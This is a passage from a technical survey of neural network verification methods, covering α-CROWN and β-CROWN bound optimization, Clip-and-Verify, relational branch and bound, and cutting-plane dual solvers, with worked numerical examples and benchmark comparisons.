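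Wang and colleagues computed some pre-activation bounds for their small fully connected networks with a mixed-integer solver, so the equality may not hold for those networks. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues does not have this problem.

### Slopes of different layers multiply

With one hidden layer, the bound is a linear function of the slopes minus absolute values of linear functions, so it is concave. In a deeper network, the slopes of successive layers multiply each other, so the bound may not be concave and an optimizer can get stuck. Dvijotham and colleagues correctly objected to optimizing Wong and Kolter's $\alpha$ for this reason.

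To see how, apply another ReLU to the running example and minimize $\mathrm{ReLU}(f(x)+3/4)$. CROWN's fixed slopes give the new neuron pre-activation bounds $-1/4$ and $7/4$, so it is unstable. With slope $\alpha_1$ for neuron 1 and $\alpha_3$ for the new neuron, the bound is

$$\alpha_3\big(\alpha_1-\tfrac14-|2\alpha_1-1|\big).$$

The bound's maximum is $1/4$, at $\alpha_1=1/2$ and $\alpha_3=1$, which equals both the LP bound and the true minimum. But $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_3=0$ is a local maximum with value 0, because near that point the bound is $\alpha_3(3/4-\alpha_1)$, which is at most 0. At the point itself, the derivative with respect to $\alpha_1$ is zero because $\alpha_3$ is zero, and raising $\alpha_3$ lowers the bound, so gradient ascent that starts there does not move.

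Whether an optimizer ends at the local maximum depends on where it starts. From CROWN's slopes $\alpha_1=\alpha_3=1$, two gradient steps of size 0.25 raise the bound from $-1/4$ to about 0.22. From $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_3=0.1$, two steps of the same size reduce $\alpha_3$ to 0, and the search ends at the local maximum.

Such traps can occur only when an unstable neuron has a zero coefficient. Suppose the pre-activation bounds are fixed and satisfy the assumption above, and the slopes are at a local maximum where every unstable neuron has a nonzero coefficient $a$. For a neuron with positive $a$, the derivative of the bound with respect to its slope is $az^*$, where $z^*$ is the neuron's relaxed input at the minimizing $x^*$. If several inputs tie for the minimum, the minimax theorem guarantees that at one of them, no permitted change in the slopes gives a first-order improvement. For that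 input, $z^*\le 0$ where the slope is 0, $z^*\ge 0$ where it is 1, and $z^*=0$ where it lies in between.

In all three cases $\alpha z^*=\mathrm{ReLU}(z^*)$, so the neuron's relaxed output lies on the true ReLU graph. The relaxed outputs of unstable neurons with negative coefficients lie on their upper edges. The relaxed values therefore satisfy every constraint of the linear program, and their objective value equals the slope bound. The slope bound can't exceed the LP optimum, and no feasible point can have a value below the optimum, so the slope bound equals the LP optimum. So if no coefficient is zero, every local maximum is global.

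This doesn't show that gradient ascent reaches a maximum in a given number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove convergence only for the case where the verifier has split every unstable neuron, so no slopes remain.

### Optimizing the pre-activation bounds

A slope optimizer can beat the linear program, as in the run that Xu and colleagues plotted, by also adjusting the slopes of the backward passes that produced $l$ and $u$. To see this in numbers, extend the running example by another layer:

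$$g(x)=(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(f(x)),\qquad x\in[-1,1].$$

For $x\le 0$ the ReLU is off and $g(x)=x+1$, and for $x\ge 0$ it is on and $g(x)=1$. The true minimum is 0, at $x=-1$. The new neuron's input is $f(x)$, with upper bound $u=1$ and a lower bound $l$ that depends on the slope of neuron 1 in the pass that bounds $f$. Its output has a negative sign, so the backward pass replaces it by the upper line:

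$$g(x)\ge (x+1)-\frac{f(x)-l}{1-l}.$$

This leaves neuron 1 with a negative coefficient, and its upper line gives $f(x)\le (x+1)/2$. The right-hand side is then smallest at $x=-1$, where it equals $l/(1-l)$.

| Slope of neuron 1 when bounding $f$ | Lower bound $l$ on $f(x)$ | Lower bound on $g(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed rule) | $-1$ | $-1/2$ |
| 3/4 | $-3/4$ | $-3/7$ |
| 1/2 (optimized) | $-1/2$ | $-1/3$ |

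With $l=-1$, the linear program also gives $-1/2$. The backward pass for $g$ uses no lower slopes, so any gain must come from optimizing the earlier pass, which computes $l$. At $\alpha=1$, the derivative of $l/(1-l)$ with respect to $l$ is $1/4$, and the derivative of $l$ with respect to $\alpha$ is $-1$. The optimizer therefore reduces $\alpha$, and at $\alpha=1/2$ the bound is $-1/3$, tighter than the linear program's bound with $l=-1$. Solving the linear program again with $l=-1/2$ also gives $-1/3$. The remaining gap to 0 comes from the relaxation, so no slope can close it.

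α-CROWN still can't give tighter bounds than the full LP of Salman and colleagues, but it could in principle match that LP if it used separate slopes for every target neuron. By the result above, the best slopes give the LP optimum for each neuron in the second hidden layer, then in the third, and so on to the output. In practice, verifiers share slopes across target neurons. Xu and colleagues use one slope per neuron for all passes, while Wang and colleagues use a separate set for each layer whose bounds they compute.

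Optimizing the pre-activation bounds also makes the problem non-concave, even without products of slopes. In the table, the bound at $\alpha=3/4$ is $-3/7\approx-0.429$, which is below $-5/12\approx-0.417$, the average of the bounds at $1/2$ and $1$. The argument about local maxima doesn't apply here because it requires $l$ and $u$ to stay constant.

### Measurements against linear programming

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on seven convolutional networks, using 200 images for each and a perturbation size of 0.3 for MNIST and $2/255$ for CIFAR-10. Architecture B has wider layers than architecture A. The suffixes are those of the original models. The table gives the share of images verified and the average time per image. The linear programs use the triangle relaxation with pre-activation bounds from the method named in the column heading.

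| Network | LP, CROWN's bounds | α-CROWN | LP, α-CROWN's bounds | β-CROWN with branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A-Adv | 3.5% (22 s) | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 14.0% (40 s) | 70.5% (21 s) |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv | 21.5% (941 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) | 21.5% (977 s) | 46.5% (32 s) |
| CIFAR-10, B-Adv-4 | 45.0% (1,570 s) | 45.0% (4.0 s) | 45.0% (1,451 s) | 54.0% (12 s) |
| CIFAR-10, A-Adv | 36.0% (123 s) | 36.0% (2.0 s) | 36.0% (122 s) | 44.0% (5.8 s) |
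| CIFAR-10, A-Adv-4 | 41.5% (147 s) | 42.0% (1.6 s) | 42.0% (152 s) | 46.0% (5.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix | 24.0% (119 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) | 25.0% (95 s) | 41.5% (50 s) |
| CIFAR-10, A-Mix-4 | 38.5% (126 s) | 38.5% (2.0 s) | 38.5% (127 s) | 50.5% (5.9 s) |

Given the same pre-activation bounds, α-CROWN and the linear program verified the same share of images on all seven networks, but the linear program took 15 to 360 times as long. This is good evidence that 20 gradient steps came close to the linear program's bound despite the non-concavity. The bounds may still have differed slightly, because a small difference changes the count only if some image's bound is close to zero.

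α-CROWN verified more images than the linear program with CROWN's bounds on three networks and the same number on the other four. The gain was 21 images on MNIST but only one or two on CIFAR-10, so on most of these networks a tighter set of pre-activation bounds made little difference to the result.

Loose pre-activation bounds did more harm. With Wong and Kolter's bounds, the linear program verified 14.5% of the images on the B-Adv network, while plain CROWN verified 21.5% without a linear program. On all seven networks, plain CROWN verified at least as many images as that linear program, in less than a second per image.

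The β-CROWN column includes branch and bound, so its results don't isolate the effect of the bound. Its lead over the linear program, which ranges from 4 to 56.5 percentage points, comes largely from splitting the problem into many cases.

The speedup measured inside a complete verifier also depends on the hardware. On the Base, Wide and Deep networks, β-CROWN with BaBSR's splitting rule took an average of 226, 118 and 6.1 seconds per property, while BaBSR with linear programs took 2,368, 2,871 and 2,751 seconds. On Base, the β-CROWN version handled about 510,000 subproblems per property and the linear programming version about 1,000. The linear programming times came from earlier publications, and by those times β-CROWN was about 10 times as fast on Base and 450 times as fast on Deep. De Palma and colleagues measured the same linear programming method on six CPU cores, and against their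 times β-CROWN was only about 6 and 128 times as fast.

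## 2021–2026: multipliers for neuron splits in branch and bound

After a split, backward linear bound propagation treats the neuron as linear but does not use the split constraint, so Xu and colleagues needed linear programs for completeness. Wang and colleagues made these linear programs unnecessary with β-CROWN, which adds one multiplier $\beta\ge 0$ to the backward pass for every split.

### The multiplier in the backward pass

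Suppose the backward pass has replaced a layer's activations by lines, so that the bound is a linear function $\sum_i a_iz_i+d$ of the layer's inputs. For a neuron $j$ that the verifier has split, β-CROWN changes this function before going on to the next layer:

- In the branch $z_j\ge 0$, it subtracts $\beta_jz_j$.
- In the branch $z_j\le 0$, it adds $\beta_jz_j$.

For every input in the branch, the extra term is zero or negative, so the function is still a lower bound on the output there. The pass then substitutes $z=Wy+b$ as usual and ends with a linear function of $x$, whose minimum over the box has a closed form. Any $\beta\ge 0$ gives a valid bound, and $\beta=0$ gives the same bound as CROWN. The change to an existing CROWN program is small, and for fixed multipliers the computation grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's.

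In the running example, the branch $2x+1\ge 0$ has $f(x)=x$. With the multiplier, the function to minimize over $[-1,1]$ is

$$x-\beta(2x+1)=(1-2\beta)x-\beta,$$

and its minimum is $-\beta-|1-2\beta|$. In the branch $2x+1\le 0$, the network computes $-(x+1)$, and adding $\beta(2x+1)$ gives the bound $\beta-1-|2\beta-1|$.

| Multiplier $\beta$ | Bound for $2x+1\ge 0$ | Bound for $2x+1\le 0$ |
|---|---|---|
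| 0 | $-1$ | $-2$ |
| 1/4 | $-3/4$ | $-5/4$ |
| 1/2 | $-1/2$ | $-1/2$ |
| 3/4 | $-5/4$ | $-3/4$ |
| 1 | $-2$ | $-1$ |

At $\beta=1/2$ both branches reach the true minimum, which proves $f(x)>-0.6$.

Gradient ascent finds this value the same way it finds good slopes. If $z^*$ is the split neuron's relaxed input at the minimizing $x^*$, the derivative of the bound with respect to $\beta$ is $-z^*$ in the branch $z\ge 0$ and $z^*$ in the branch $z\le 0$. The optimizer therefore raises $\beta$ when $x^*$ violates the split constraint and lowers it, but never below zero, when the constraint holds strictly. At $\beta=0$ in the branch $2x+1\ge 0$, the minimizer is $x^*=-1$ with $z^*=-1$, so the derivative is 1 and a step of size $1/2$ reaches the optimum.

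The optimizer adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ of the unsplit neurons at the same time. On the wider region $[-2,1]$, where both neurons are unstable, take the branch $x+1\ge 0$ of a split on neuron 2. The bound is

$$-\frac{1+\beta}{2}-\frac32\,|2\alpha-1-\beta|.$$

With $\alpha$ fixed at 1, the best multiplier raises the bound from $-2$ to $-1$. Optimizing $\alpha$ as well raises the bound to $-1/2$, at $\alpha=1/2$ and $\beta=0$.

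### The same multiplier in the dual problem

Wang and colleagues also derive the method from the linear program with split constraints. The derivation follows Wong and Kolter's, with one more multiplier for each split neuron. The constraint $z\ge 0$ adds the penalty $-\beta z$, and $z\le 0$ adds $\beta z$. Setting the coefficient of $z$ to zero then changes two rules of the dual network:

$$\nu=\hat\nu+\beta\quad\text{for a neuron split to }z\ge 0,\qquad \nu=-\beta\quad\text{for a neuron split to }z\le 0 .$$

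Without the multipliers, these values would be $\hat\nu$ and 0, as they are for neurons that are always on or always off. The objective $J$ does not change. In the example, $\hat\nu=-1$ for neuron 1, so $\nu=\beta-1$ in the branch $2x+1\ge 0$. Lagrangian decomposition reaches the same bound with $\rho_1=\beta-1$ because it leaves that multiplier free.

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together cover the linear program's multipliers, their best values give the program's optimal value for fixed pre-activation bounds, apart from the exception at the triangle's corners.

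### Empty branches and completeness

Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the exact problem in each branch is a linear program. The bound no longer depends on any relaxation slopes and is concave in $\beta$, so gradient ascent with a line search converges to the exact minimum. Branch and bound with β-CROWN is therefore complete without a linear programming solver.

Some branches contain no input at all. Their dual bound has no upper limit, and the verifier can use this to detect them. On $[-2,1]$, neuron 1 is on only if $x\ge -1/2$ and neuron 2 is off only if $x\le -1$, so no input satisfies both conditions. The network would compute $2x+1$ in this branch, and with multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ the function to minimize is

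$$(2-2\beta_1+\beta_2)\,x+1-\beta_1+\beta_2 .$$

Choosing $\beta_2=2\beta_1-2$ cancels $x$ and leaves a lower bound of $\beta_1-1$, which keeps growing as the optimizer raises $\beta_1$. At $\beta_1=3$ the bound is 2, although $f$ never exceeds 1 on the region. In practice the verifier discards the branch as soon as its bound proves the property, so it does not have to detect that the branch is empty.

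The multipliers also make it possible to prove $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\ge 0$, the example Xu and colleagues used to show that their verifier was incomplete. When one neuron is on and the other is off, a multiplier of 1 on the first neuron's constraint cancels $x$ and raises the bound from $-1$ to 0.

Completeness matters less in practice than this argument suggests. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam with preset step sizes instead of a line search, and they note that most runs finish or time out long before every unstable neuron is split.

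### What the verifier recomputes in each branch

A split also changes the possible inputs of other neurons, so their pre-activation bounds could be tightened in each branch. β-CROWN supports this in principle, using either a separate set of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every neuron it bounds or a shared set for each layer.

Even with sharing, Wang and colleagues found that optimizing the pre-activation bounds was too slow to repeat in every branch, so their verifier does it once, before any split. Afterwards it changes only the split neuron's bounds, setting $l=0$ or $u=0$. This gives looser bounds but lets the verifier process many more subproblems. BaDNB does the same.

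### Results against other complete verifiers

The main experiment used the Base, Wide and Deep networks again, with a one-hour limit per property. β-CROWN ran once with BaBSR's rule for choosing the neuron to split and once with BaDNB's rule, filtered smart branching (FSB).

| Verifier | Base: mean time (timeouts) | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
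| Linear programs with a learned splitting rule | 1,795 s (33%) | 1,367 s (15%) | 1,055 s (4%) |
| Optimized slopes without $\beta$ (Xu and colleagues) | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The numbers for the other verifiers come from earlier publications, so differences in hardware account for part of the gaps. The averages also depend heavily on timeouts. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts of β-CROWN with FSB on Base contribute 108 seconds to its average of 118, and the properties it solved took about 10 seconds each. By the same calculation, BaDNB needed about 60 seconds per solved property.

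β-CROWN led BaDNB on Base mostly because it processed each subproblem faster. It handled about 208,000 subproblems per property in less than half the time BaDNB took to handle 38,000. On Deep, β-CROWN needed fewer subproblems, 41 compared with 368.

On a single CPU core, β-CROWN with FSB averaged 249 seconds on Base with 4% timeouts, still faster than BaDNB on a GPU. With a GPU, β-CROWN processed 26 times as many subproblems but solved only one more property. On Deep, where every run solved every property, the GPU cut the time from 47 to 5.7 seconds.

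Wang and colleagues also switched off parts of the method. The table shows mean times with FSB on Base and Wide.

| Optimized parameters | Base, fixed pre-activation bounds | Base, optimized pre-activation bounds | Wide, fixed | Wide, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ only | 234 s | 164 s | 148 s | 149 s |
| $\beta$ only | 174 s | 163 s | 103 s | 89 s |
| both | 140 s | 118 s | 91 s | 78 s |

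Optimizing $\beta$ alone was at least as fast as optimizing $\alpha$ alone in all four columns, and optimizing both was always fastest. On Deep, optimizing the pre-activation bounds made the full method slightly slower (5.7 seconds instead of 5.2), because the properties were so easy that the extra work took more time than it saved.

### Stopping the search early

The lowest bound among the open subproblems is a valid bound for the original problem, so a verifier can stop branch and bound at any time and return it. Wang and colleagues used β-CROWN this way and compared it with PRIMA, which gets tighter bounds by relaxing several neurons jointly. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each method verified and the average time per image. The last column gives the share for which a PGD attack found no adversarial example, which is an upper limit on the share that any method can verify.

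| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN with FSB | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 16.0% | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 15.8% | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7.0 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 71.1% | 77.5% (11 s) | 79.3% (3.1 s) | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 35.9% | 44.6% (13 s) | 46.3% (6.8 s) | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 42.1% | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15.3 s) | 55.0% |
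| CIFAR-10, residual | 24.1% | 24.8% (1.7 s) | 24.8% (1.6 s) | 24.8% |

On these networks, computing loose bounds for many subproblems verified at least as many images as computing a tight bound for one problem. On the small MNIST convolutional network, β-CROWN left only 0.5% of the images undecided. The comparison in the first row is less clear-cut, because a mixed-integer solver computed some of the pre-activation bounds for that network and used most of the time budget.

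α,β-CROWN, the verifier that grew out of this work, won the 2021 verification competition with the highest total score. Wang and colleagues list its limits, which include the size of the networks (far below those for ImageNet) and activations without linear pieces, for which completeness is hard to guarantee.

### Clip-and-Verify

Optimizing $\beta$ achieves less if the verifier keeps the other neurons' pre-activation bounds from before the first split. In the running example on $[-2,1]$, suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 and keeps the range $[-1,2]$ for neuron 2. The best multipliers then give a bound of $-1$ in both branches, the same as the LP bound before the split. But neuron 2's actual range is narrower in each branch. If $2x+1\ge 0$, then $x\ge -1/2$ and $x+1$ lies in $[1/2,2]$, so neuron 2 is always on.

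Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, use the split constraints to update the pre-activation bounds without a new backward pass. The pass that bounded a neuron at the start also produced linear functions of the input that lie below and above the neuron's input $z$:

$$\underline A^Tx+\underline c\;\le\; z\;\le\;\overline A^Tx+\overline c .$$

In the branch $z\ge 0$, every input must satisfy $\overline A^Tx+\overline c\ge 0$, and in the branch $z\le 0$ it must satisfy $\underline A^Tx+\underline c\le 0$. Each split becomes a linear inequality on the input without extra computation. For a neuron in the first hidden layer, the inequality is exact. For deeper neurons, it keeps every input in the branch but may also admit inputs from the other branch.

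**Relaxed clipping** uses these inequalities to shrink the input box. Write an inequality as $g^Tx+h\le 0$, and let the box have centre $\hat x$ and half-widths $\epsilon_j$. If $g_i>0$, then

$$x_i\le\frac{-h-\sum_{j\ne i}\big(g_j\hat x_j-|g_j|\epsilon_j\big)}{g_i},$$

because the sum is the smallest value that the other terms can take. If $g_i<0$, the same expression is a lower limit. The verifier then evaluates the stored linear functions again on the smaller box to get new bounds for every neuron. For a network with three hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, Zhou and colleagues give a time of 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for running the full propagation again.

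In the running example on $[-1,1]$, the branch $2x+1\ge 0$ gives $x\ge -1/2$ and $f(x)=x$, so the bound is $-1/2$ without any $\beta$. The other branch has $x\le -1/2$ and $f(x)=-(x+1)$, which also gives $-1/2$. On $[-2,1]$, clipping still gives $-1/2$ in both branches, while β-CROWN with the old pre-activation bounds gave only $-1$.

However, a box cannot represent every constraint. With two inputs in $[-1,1]$ and the constraint $x_1+x_2\le 0$, each input can still take any value in its range, so the box does not shrink. The lower bound on $-x_1-x_2$ over this box is $-2$, although the constraint implies that $-x_1-x_2\ge 0$.

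**Complete clipping** recovers such losses by applying the constraint directly to the linear function $a^Tx+c$ that bounds a neuron. With one multiplier $\beta\ge 0$, the bound is

$$D(\beta)=(a+\beta g)^T\hat x-\sum_j|a_j+\beta g_j|\,\epsilon_j+c+\beta h .$$

β-CROWN maximizes a function of this kind by gradient ascent, but with one constraint the verifier can find the maximum exactly. $D$ is concave and consists of straight pieces that meet where some $a_j+\beta g_j=0$, so the verifier sorts these points and takes the one at which the slope stops being positive. In the two-input example, $D(\beta)=-2|\beta-1|$ and the maximum is 0, at $\beta=1$. In the branch $2x+1\ge 0$ of the running example, the only such point is $\beta=1/2$, the optimum from the table.

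With several constraints, the verifier optimizes one multiplier at a time while holding the others fixed. The result of a single pass depends on the order of the constraints and may fall short of the optimum, but the bound is still valid. In a test inside branch and bound, one pass took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while the commercial solver Gurobi, stopped after 10 iterations, took 2.47 seconds to reach similar accuracy.

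### Reusing the output bound as a constraint

A verifier that splits the input box instead of neurons has no split constraints to use, but Zhou and colleagues derive an inequality from the output bound. If propagation gives $f(x)\ge A^Tx+d$, the property already holds wherever the right-hand side is large enough, so only the remaining inputs need to be verified.

In the running example on $[-1,1]$, CROWN's fixed slope gives $f(x)\ge x$, which proves $f(x)>-0.6$ for every $x>-0.6$. Clipping leaves the box $[-1,-0.6]$, where neuron 1 is always off and $f(x)=-(x+1)\ge -0.4$. This proves the property without optimizing a slope or splitting, whereas input splitting with the same slope rule needed two cuts. When a split is necessary, Zhou and colleagues cut the box first, then clip each half with the parent's inequality, which removes more than clipping the parent does.

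### Results for clipping

Three benchmark sets from the verification competition tested clipping with input splitting. They cover neural controllers (lsnc), aircraft collision-avoidance networks (acasxu), and networks for computer systems (nn4sys). The table lists the total time for the verified properties and the number of subproblems, in millions. Relaxed clipping here includes cutting before clipping.

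| Method | lsnc | acasxu | nn4sys |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 115 s, 142.3 | 281 s, 7.2 | 1,581 s, 4.4 |
| Relaxed clipping | 98 s, 66.4 | 150 s, 2.6 | 1,166 s, 2.3 |
| Complete clipping | 84 s, 5.3 | 169 s, 1.5 | 2,846 s, 2.1 |

Complete clipping left the fewest subproblems on all three sets but took longer on each subproblem. On lsnc it reduced the number of subproblems by 96% but the time by only 27%, and on nn4sys it was much slower than no clipping. It verified one more property on acasxu and no additional ones on the other two sets.

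Clipping mattered more on three harder control problems. Each required a proof that a neural controller is stable over a large region of physical states, with a limit of three days. The slides in which Zhou and colleagues present the work give these times:

| Control problem | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 1,602 s | 484 s | 142 s |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | over 3 days | 209,504 s | 78,818 s |
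| The same quadrotor, larger region | over 3 days | over 3 days | 104,614 s |

For neuron splitting, Zhou and colleagues added complete clipping to β-CROWN and to BICCOS, a method that also uses cutting planes inferred from closed branches. The table gives the number of verified properties.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN, clipped | BICCOS | BICCOS, clipped | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
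| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Clipping alone did at least as well as cutting planes alone on three of the four sets, and combining them did best on all four. Even with the combination, many cifar100 properties remain unresolved. On a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters and operations other than ReLU, clipping raised the share of verified properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

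### Dual values as scores for choosing a split

Complete clipping is too slow to apply to every neuron of a large network, so the verifier uses it only on neurons that seem likely to matter. Zhou and colleagues choose these neurons with part of the BaBSR score, which reuses numbers from the dual bound and also helps β-CROWN decide where to split.

In Wong and Kolter's objective $J$, an unstable neuron with bias $b$ contributes $-\nu b+l[\nu]_+$, where $\nu=r\hat\nu$ and $r=u/(u-l)$. A split to $z\ge 0$ changes $\nu$ to $\hat\nu$, a split to $z\le 0$ changes it to 0, and both remove the price of the relaxation, $l[\nu]_+$. If nothing else changed, the bound would rise by

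$$(r-1)\,\hat\nu b+r|l|[\hat\nu]_+\quad\text{for } z\ge 0,\qquad r\,\hat\nu b+r|l|[\hat\nu]_+\quad\text{for } z\le 0 .$$

One backward pass supplies every number in these formulas, so scoring a neuron takes only a few operations. The estimate is rough because a split also changes the coefficients in all earlier layers.

On $[-2,1]$, the estimates are $1/2$ and $-1/2$ for neuron 1 and $1/3$ and $4/3$ for neuron 2, so neuron 2 looks better. If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, it is the right choice, because splitting neuron 1 leaves the LP bound at $-1$ in both branches, while splitting neuron 2 raises it to $-1/2$ and $0$. The estimates are less accurate about the size of the gains, which for neuron 2 with optimized slopes are actually $1$ and $3/2$, starting from Wong and Kolter's bound of $-3/2$. β-CROWN's times on Base, 226 seconds with BaBSR and 118 seconds with FSB, indicate how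 much time a verifier can save by checking the best candidates with real bounds.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the score to properties that compare two runs of a network. It considers global robustness, which requires that the outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The linear program contains two copies of the network and, for each neuron, the difference between the copies.

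If the difference $\Delta z$ before the activation lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$, the difference $\Delta y$ after a ReLU satisfies

$$\frac{L(U-\Delta z)}{U-L}\;\le\;\Delta y\;\le\;\frac{U(\Delta z-L)}{U-L}.$$

Their verifier, SABRE, splits on the sign of $\Delta z$. For $\Delta z\ge 0$ this tightens the relaxation to $0\le\Delta y\le\Delta z$, and for $\Delta z\le 0$ to $\Delta z\le\Delta y\le 0$. Neither case determines $\Delta y$ exactly, so the method remains incomplete even after every possible split. To choose the split, SABRE takes the dual of the linear program and estimates the change in each neuron's terms, as BaBSR does. It uses the dual only for this choice and computes the bounds with a linear program.

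RaVeN, an earlier verifier that does not split, solved 115 of the 817 problems in the experiments. The table shows how many more each splitting method solved within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Single neurons, BaBSR-style score | Single neurons, score from the relational dual | Differences (SABRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 12 | 9 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 23 | 27 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 6 | 8 | 27 |
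| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 24 | 23 | 33 |

Most of SABRE's lead comes from splitting differences rather than single neurons, since the score from the relational dual helped little when the verifier applied it to them. The score still matters for choosing which difference to split. With random choices, SABRE solved 44 problems instead of 67 on ACAS Xu and 11 instead of 27 on the convolutional MNIST network.

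SABRE did worse than single-neuron splitting on CIFAR-10 because it solved few of the problems with the smallest input difference. At $\varepsilon=1/256$ it solved 5 problems and the other methods solved 16 each, but at $3/256$ it solved 8 and they solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the weak result at $1/256$ to the CIFAR-10 network's many unstable neurons. When the two inputs are close together, the differences are already small, so splitting one of them tightens the output bound very little.

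## 2021–2025: multipliers for cutting planes and other constraints beyond the triangle

Before any split, optimizing slopes or multipliers for the triangle relaxation can at best reach the LP bound. A verifier can raise this limit by adding *cutting planes*, or cuts, which are linear inequalities that every true network execution satisfies but some relaxed points violate. Each cut gets a multiplier, and by weak duality any non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound, as with split constraints.

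### Two neurons and one cut

Take two inputs in $[-1,1]$, the neurons $y_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, and minimize $-y_1-y_2$. The true minimum is $-2$. Both pre-activations range over $[-2,2]$, so the upper edges of the triangles are

$$y_1\le\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1,\qquad y_2\le\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1 .$$

Adding them gives $-y_1-y_2\ge -x_1-2\ge -3$. The LP bound is exactly $-3$, attained at $x=(1,0)$ with both outputs set to $3/2$, although the real neurons output 1 there.

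The inequality $y_1+y_2\le x_1+1$ rules this point out. It holds for the real network in every case. If both neurons are on, the left side is $2x_1$, and $x_1\le 1$. If one is on, it is $x_1+|x_2|$, and if both are off, it is 0. With a multiplier $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the objective becomes

$$-y_1-y_2+\gamma\,(y_1+y_2-x_1-1).$$

The outputs now have coefficient $-(1-\gamma)$, which is still not positive, so the upper edges apply and the linear bound is $-x_1-2+\gamma$, which is at least $-3+\gamma$. At $\gamma=1$, this constant equals the true minimum.

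### Exponentially many constraints per neuron

Cuts can also tighten the relaxation of a single neuron. Let $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(w^Tx+b)$, where $x$ now stands for the outputs of the previous layer, and let $s$ be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let $m_j$ and $M_j$ be the smallest and largest values of $w_jx_j$ over the known range of $x_j$. For any subset $I$ of the inputs,

$$y\le\sum_{j\in I}\big(w_jx_j-(1-s)\,m_j\big)+s\Big(b+\sum_{j\notin I}M_j\Big).$$

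The right side is $w^Tx+b$ with some terms replaced by their maxima if the neuron is on, and a sum of non-negative terms if it is off. Anderson and colleagues published this relaxation in 2020, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used an equivalent form that eliminates $s$. In the two-neuron example, the subset $\{x_2\}$ gives $y_1\le 1+x_2$ and $y_2\le 1-x_2$. Adding these gives $y_1+y_2\le 2$, so the relaxation is exact without any constraint linking the two neurons.

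The $n$ inputs of a neuron have $2^n$ subsets, too many to list, but finding the constraint that a given point violates most takes linear time. The right side is a sum over inputs, so it is smallest when $I$ contains each $j$ for which $w_jx_j-(1-s)m_j$ is smaller than $sM_j$.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) builds two dual solvers on this fact. In both, every constraint has a multiplier and the remaining variables only have to stay within their ranges, so the inner minimum has a closed form. The relaxation also needs each neuron's pre-activation bounds as separate constraints, because without them it can be looser than the triangle.

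**Active Set** stores multipliers for a few constraints and treats all others as zero, which is always permitted. It starts with Big-M, a solver for the triangle relaxation alone, and then adds constraints at regular intervals. As in the earlier duals, a multiplier's derivative is the violation of its constraint, so adding the most violated constraint should improve the bound fastest at first. In the experiments on bound quality, the solver ran 500 steps on the triangle relaxation, then added two constraints per neuron every 450 steps, up to seven.

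**Saddle Point** saves memory by storing a few sums over the multipliers instead of a growing set of constraints. The bound depends on the multipliers only through these sums, whose size is linear in the number of neurons. The solver updates the sums with a Frank–Wolfe method, which moves part of the way towards a corner of the permitted region at each step. At a corner, each neuron has at most one constraint with a nonzero multiplier, so an update adds at most one new term per neuron. The method needs a bounded region, so De Palma and colleagues cap the total of each neuron's multipliers. A cap that is too low excludes the best multipliers, which makes the bound looser but still valid.

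### When the tighter relaxation saved time

On a CIFAR-10 network trained without a defence, 600 steps of Active Set gave better bounds on average than Gurobi with one cut per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Saddle Point rarely improved on the triangle solver in only 80 steps, but it caught up with Active Set when run for longer.

De Palma and colleagues also tested the solvers inside branch and bound, on the Base, Wide and Deep networks with BaBSR's splitting rule and a one-hour limit. The table gives mean times, with the share of timeouts in brackets. In the Active Set and Saddle Point rows, the verifier uses Big-M on easy subproblems.

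| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, proximal Lagrangian decomposition | 884 s (22%) | 568 s (13%) | 281 s (5%) |
| Triangle, Big-M | 827 s (19%) | 534 s (12%) | 253 s (4%) |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 415 s (7%) | 163 s (3%) | 200 s (2%) |
| Active Set, 600 steps | 360 s (6%) | 181 s (3%) | 148 s (1%) |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps | 463 s (6%) | 286 s (3%) | 251 s (1%) |
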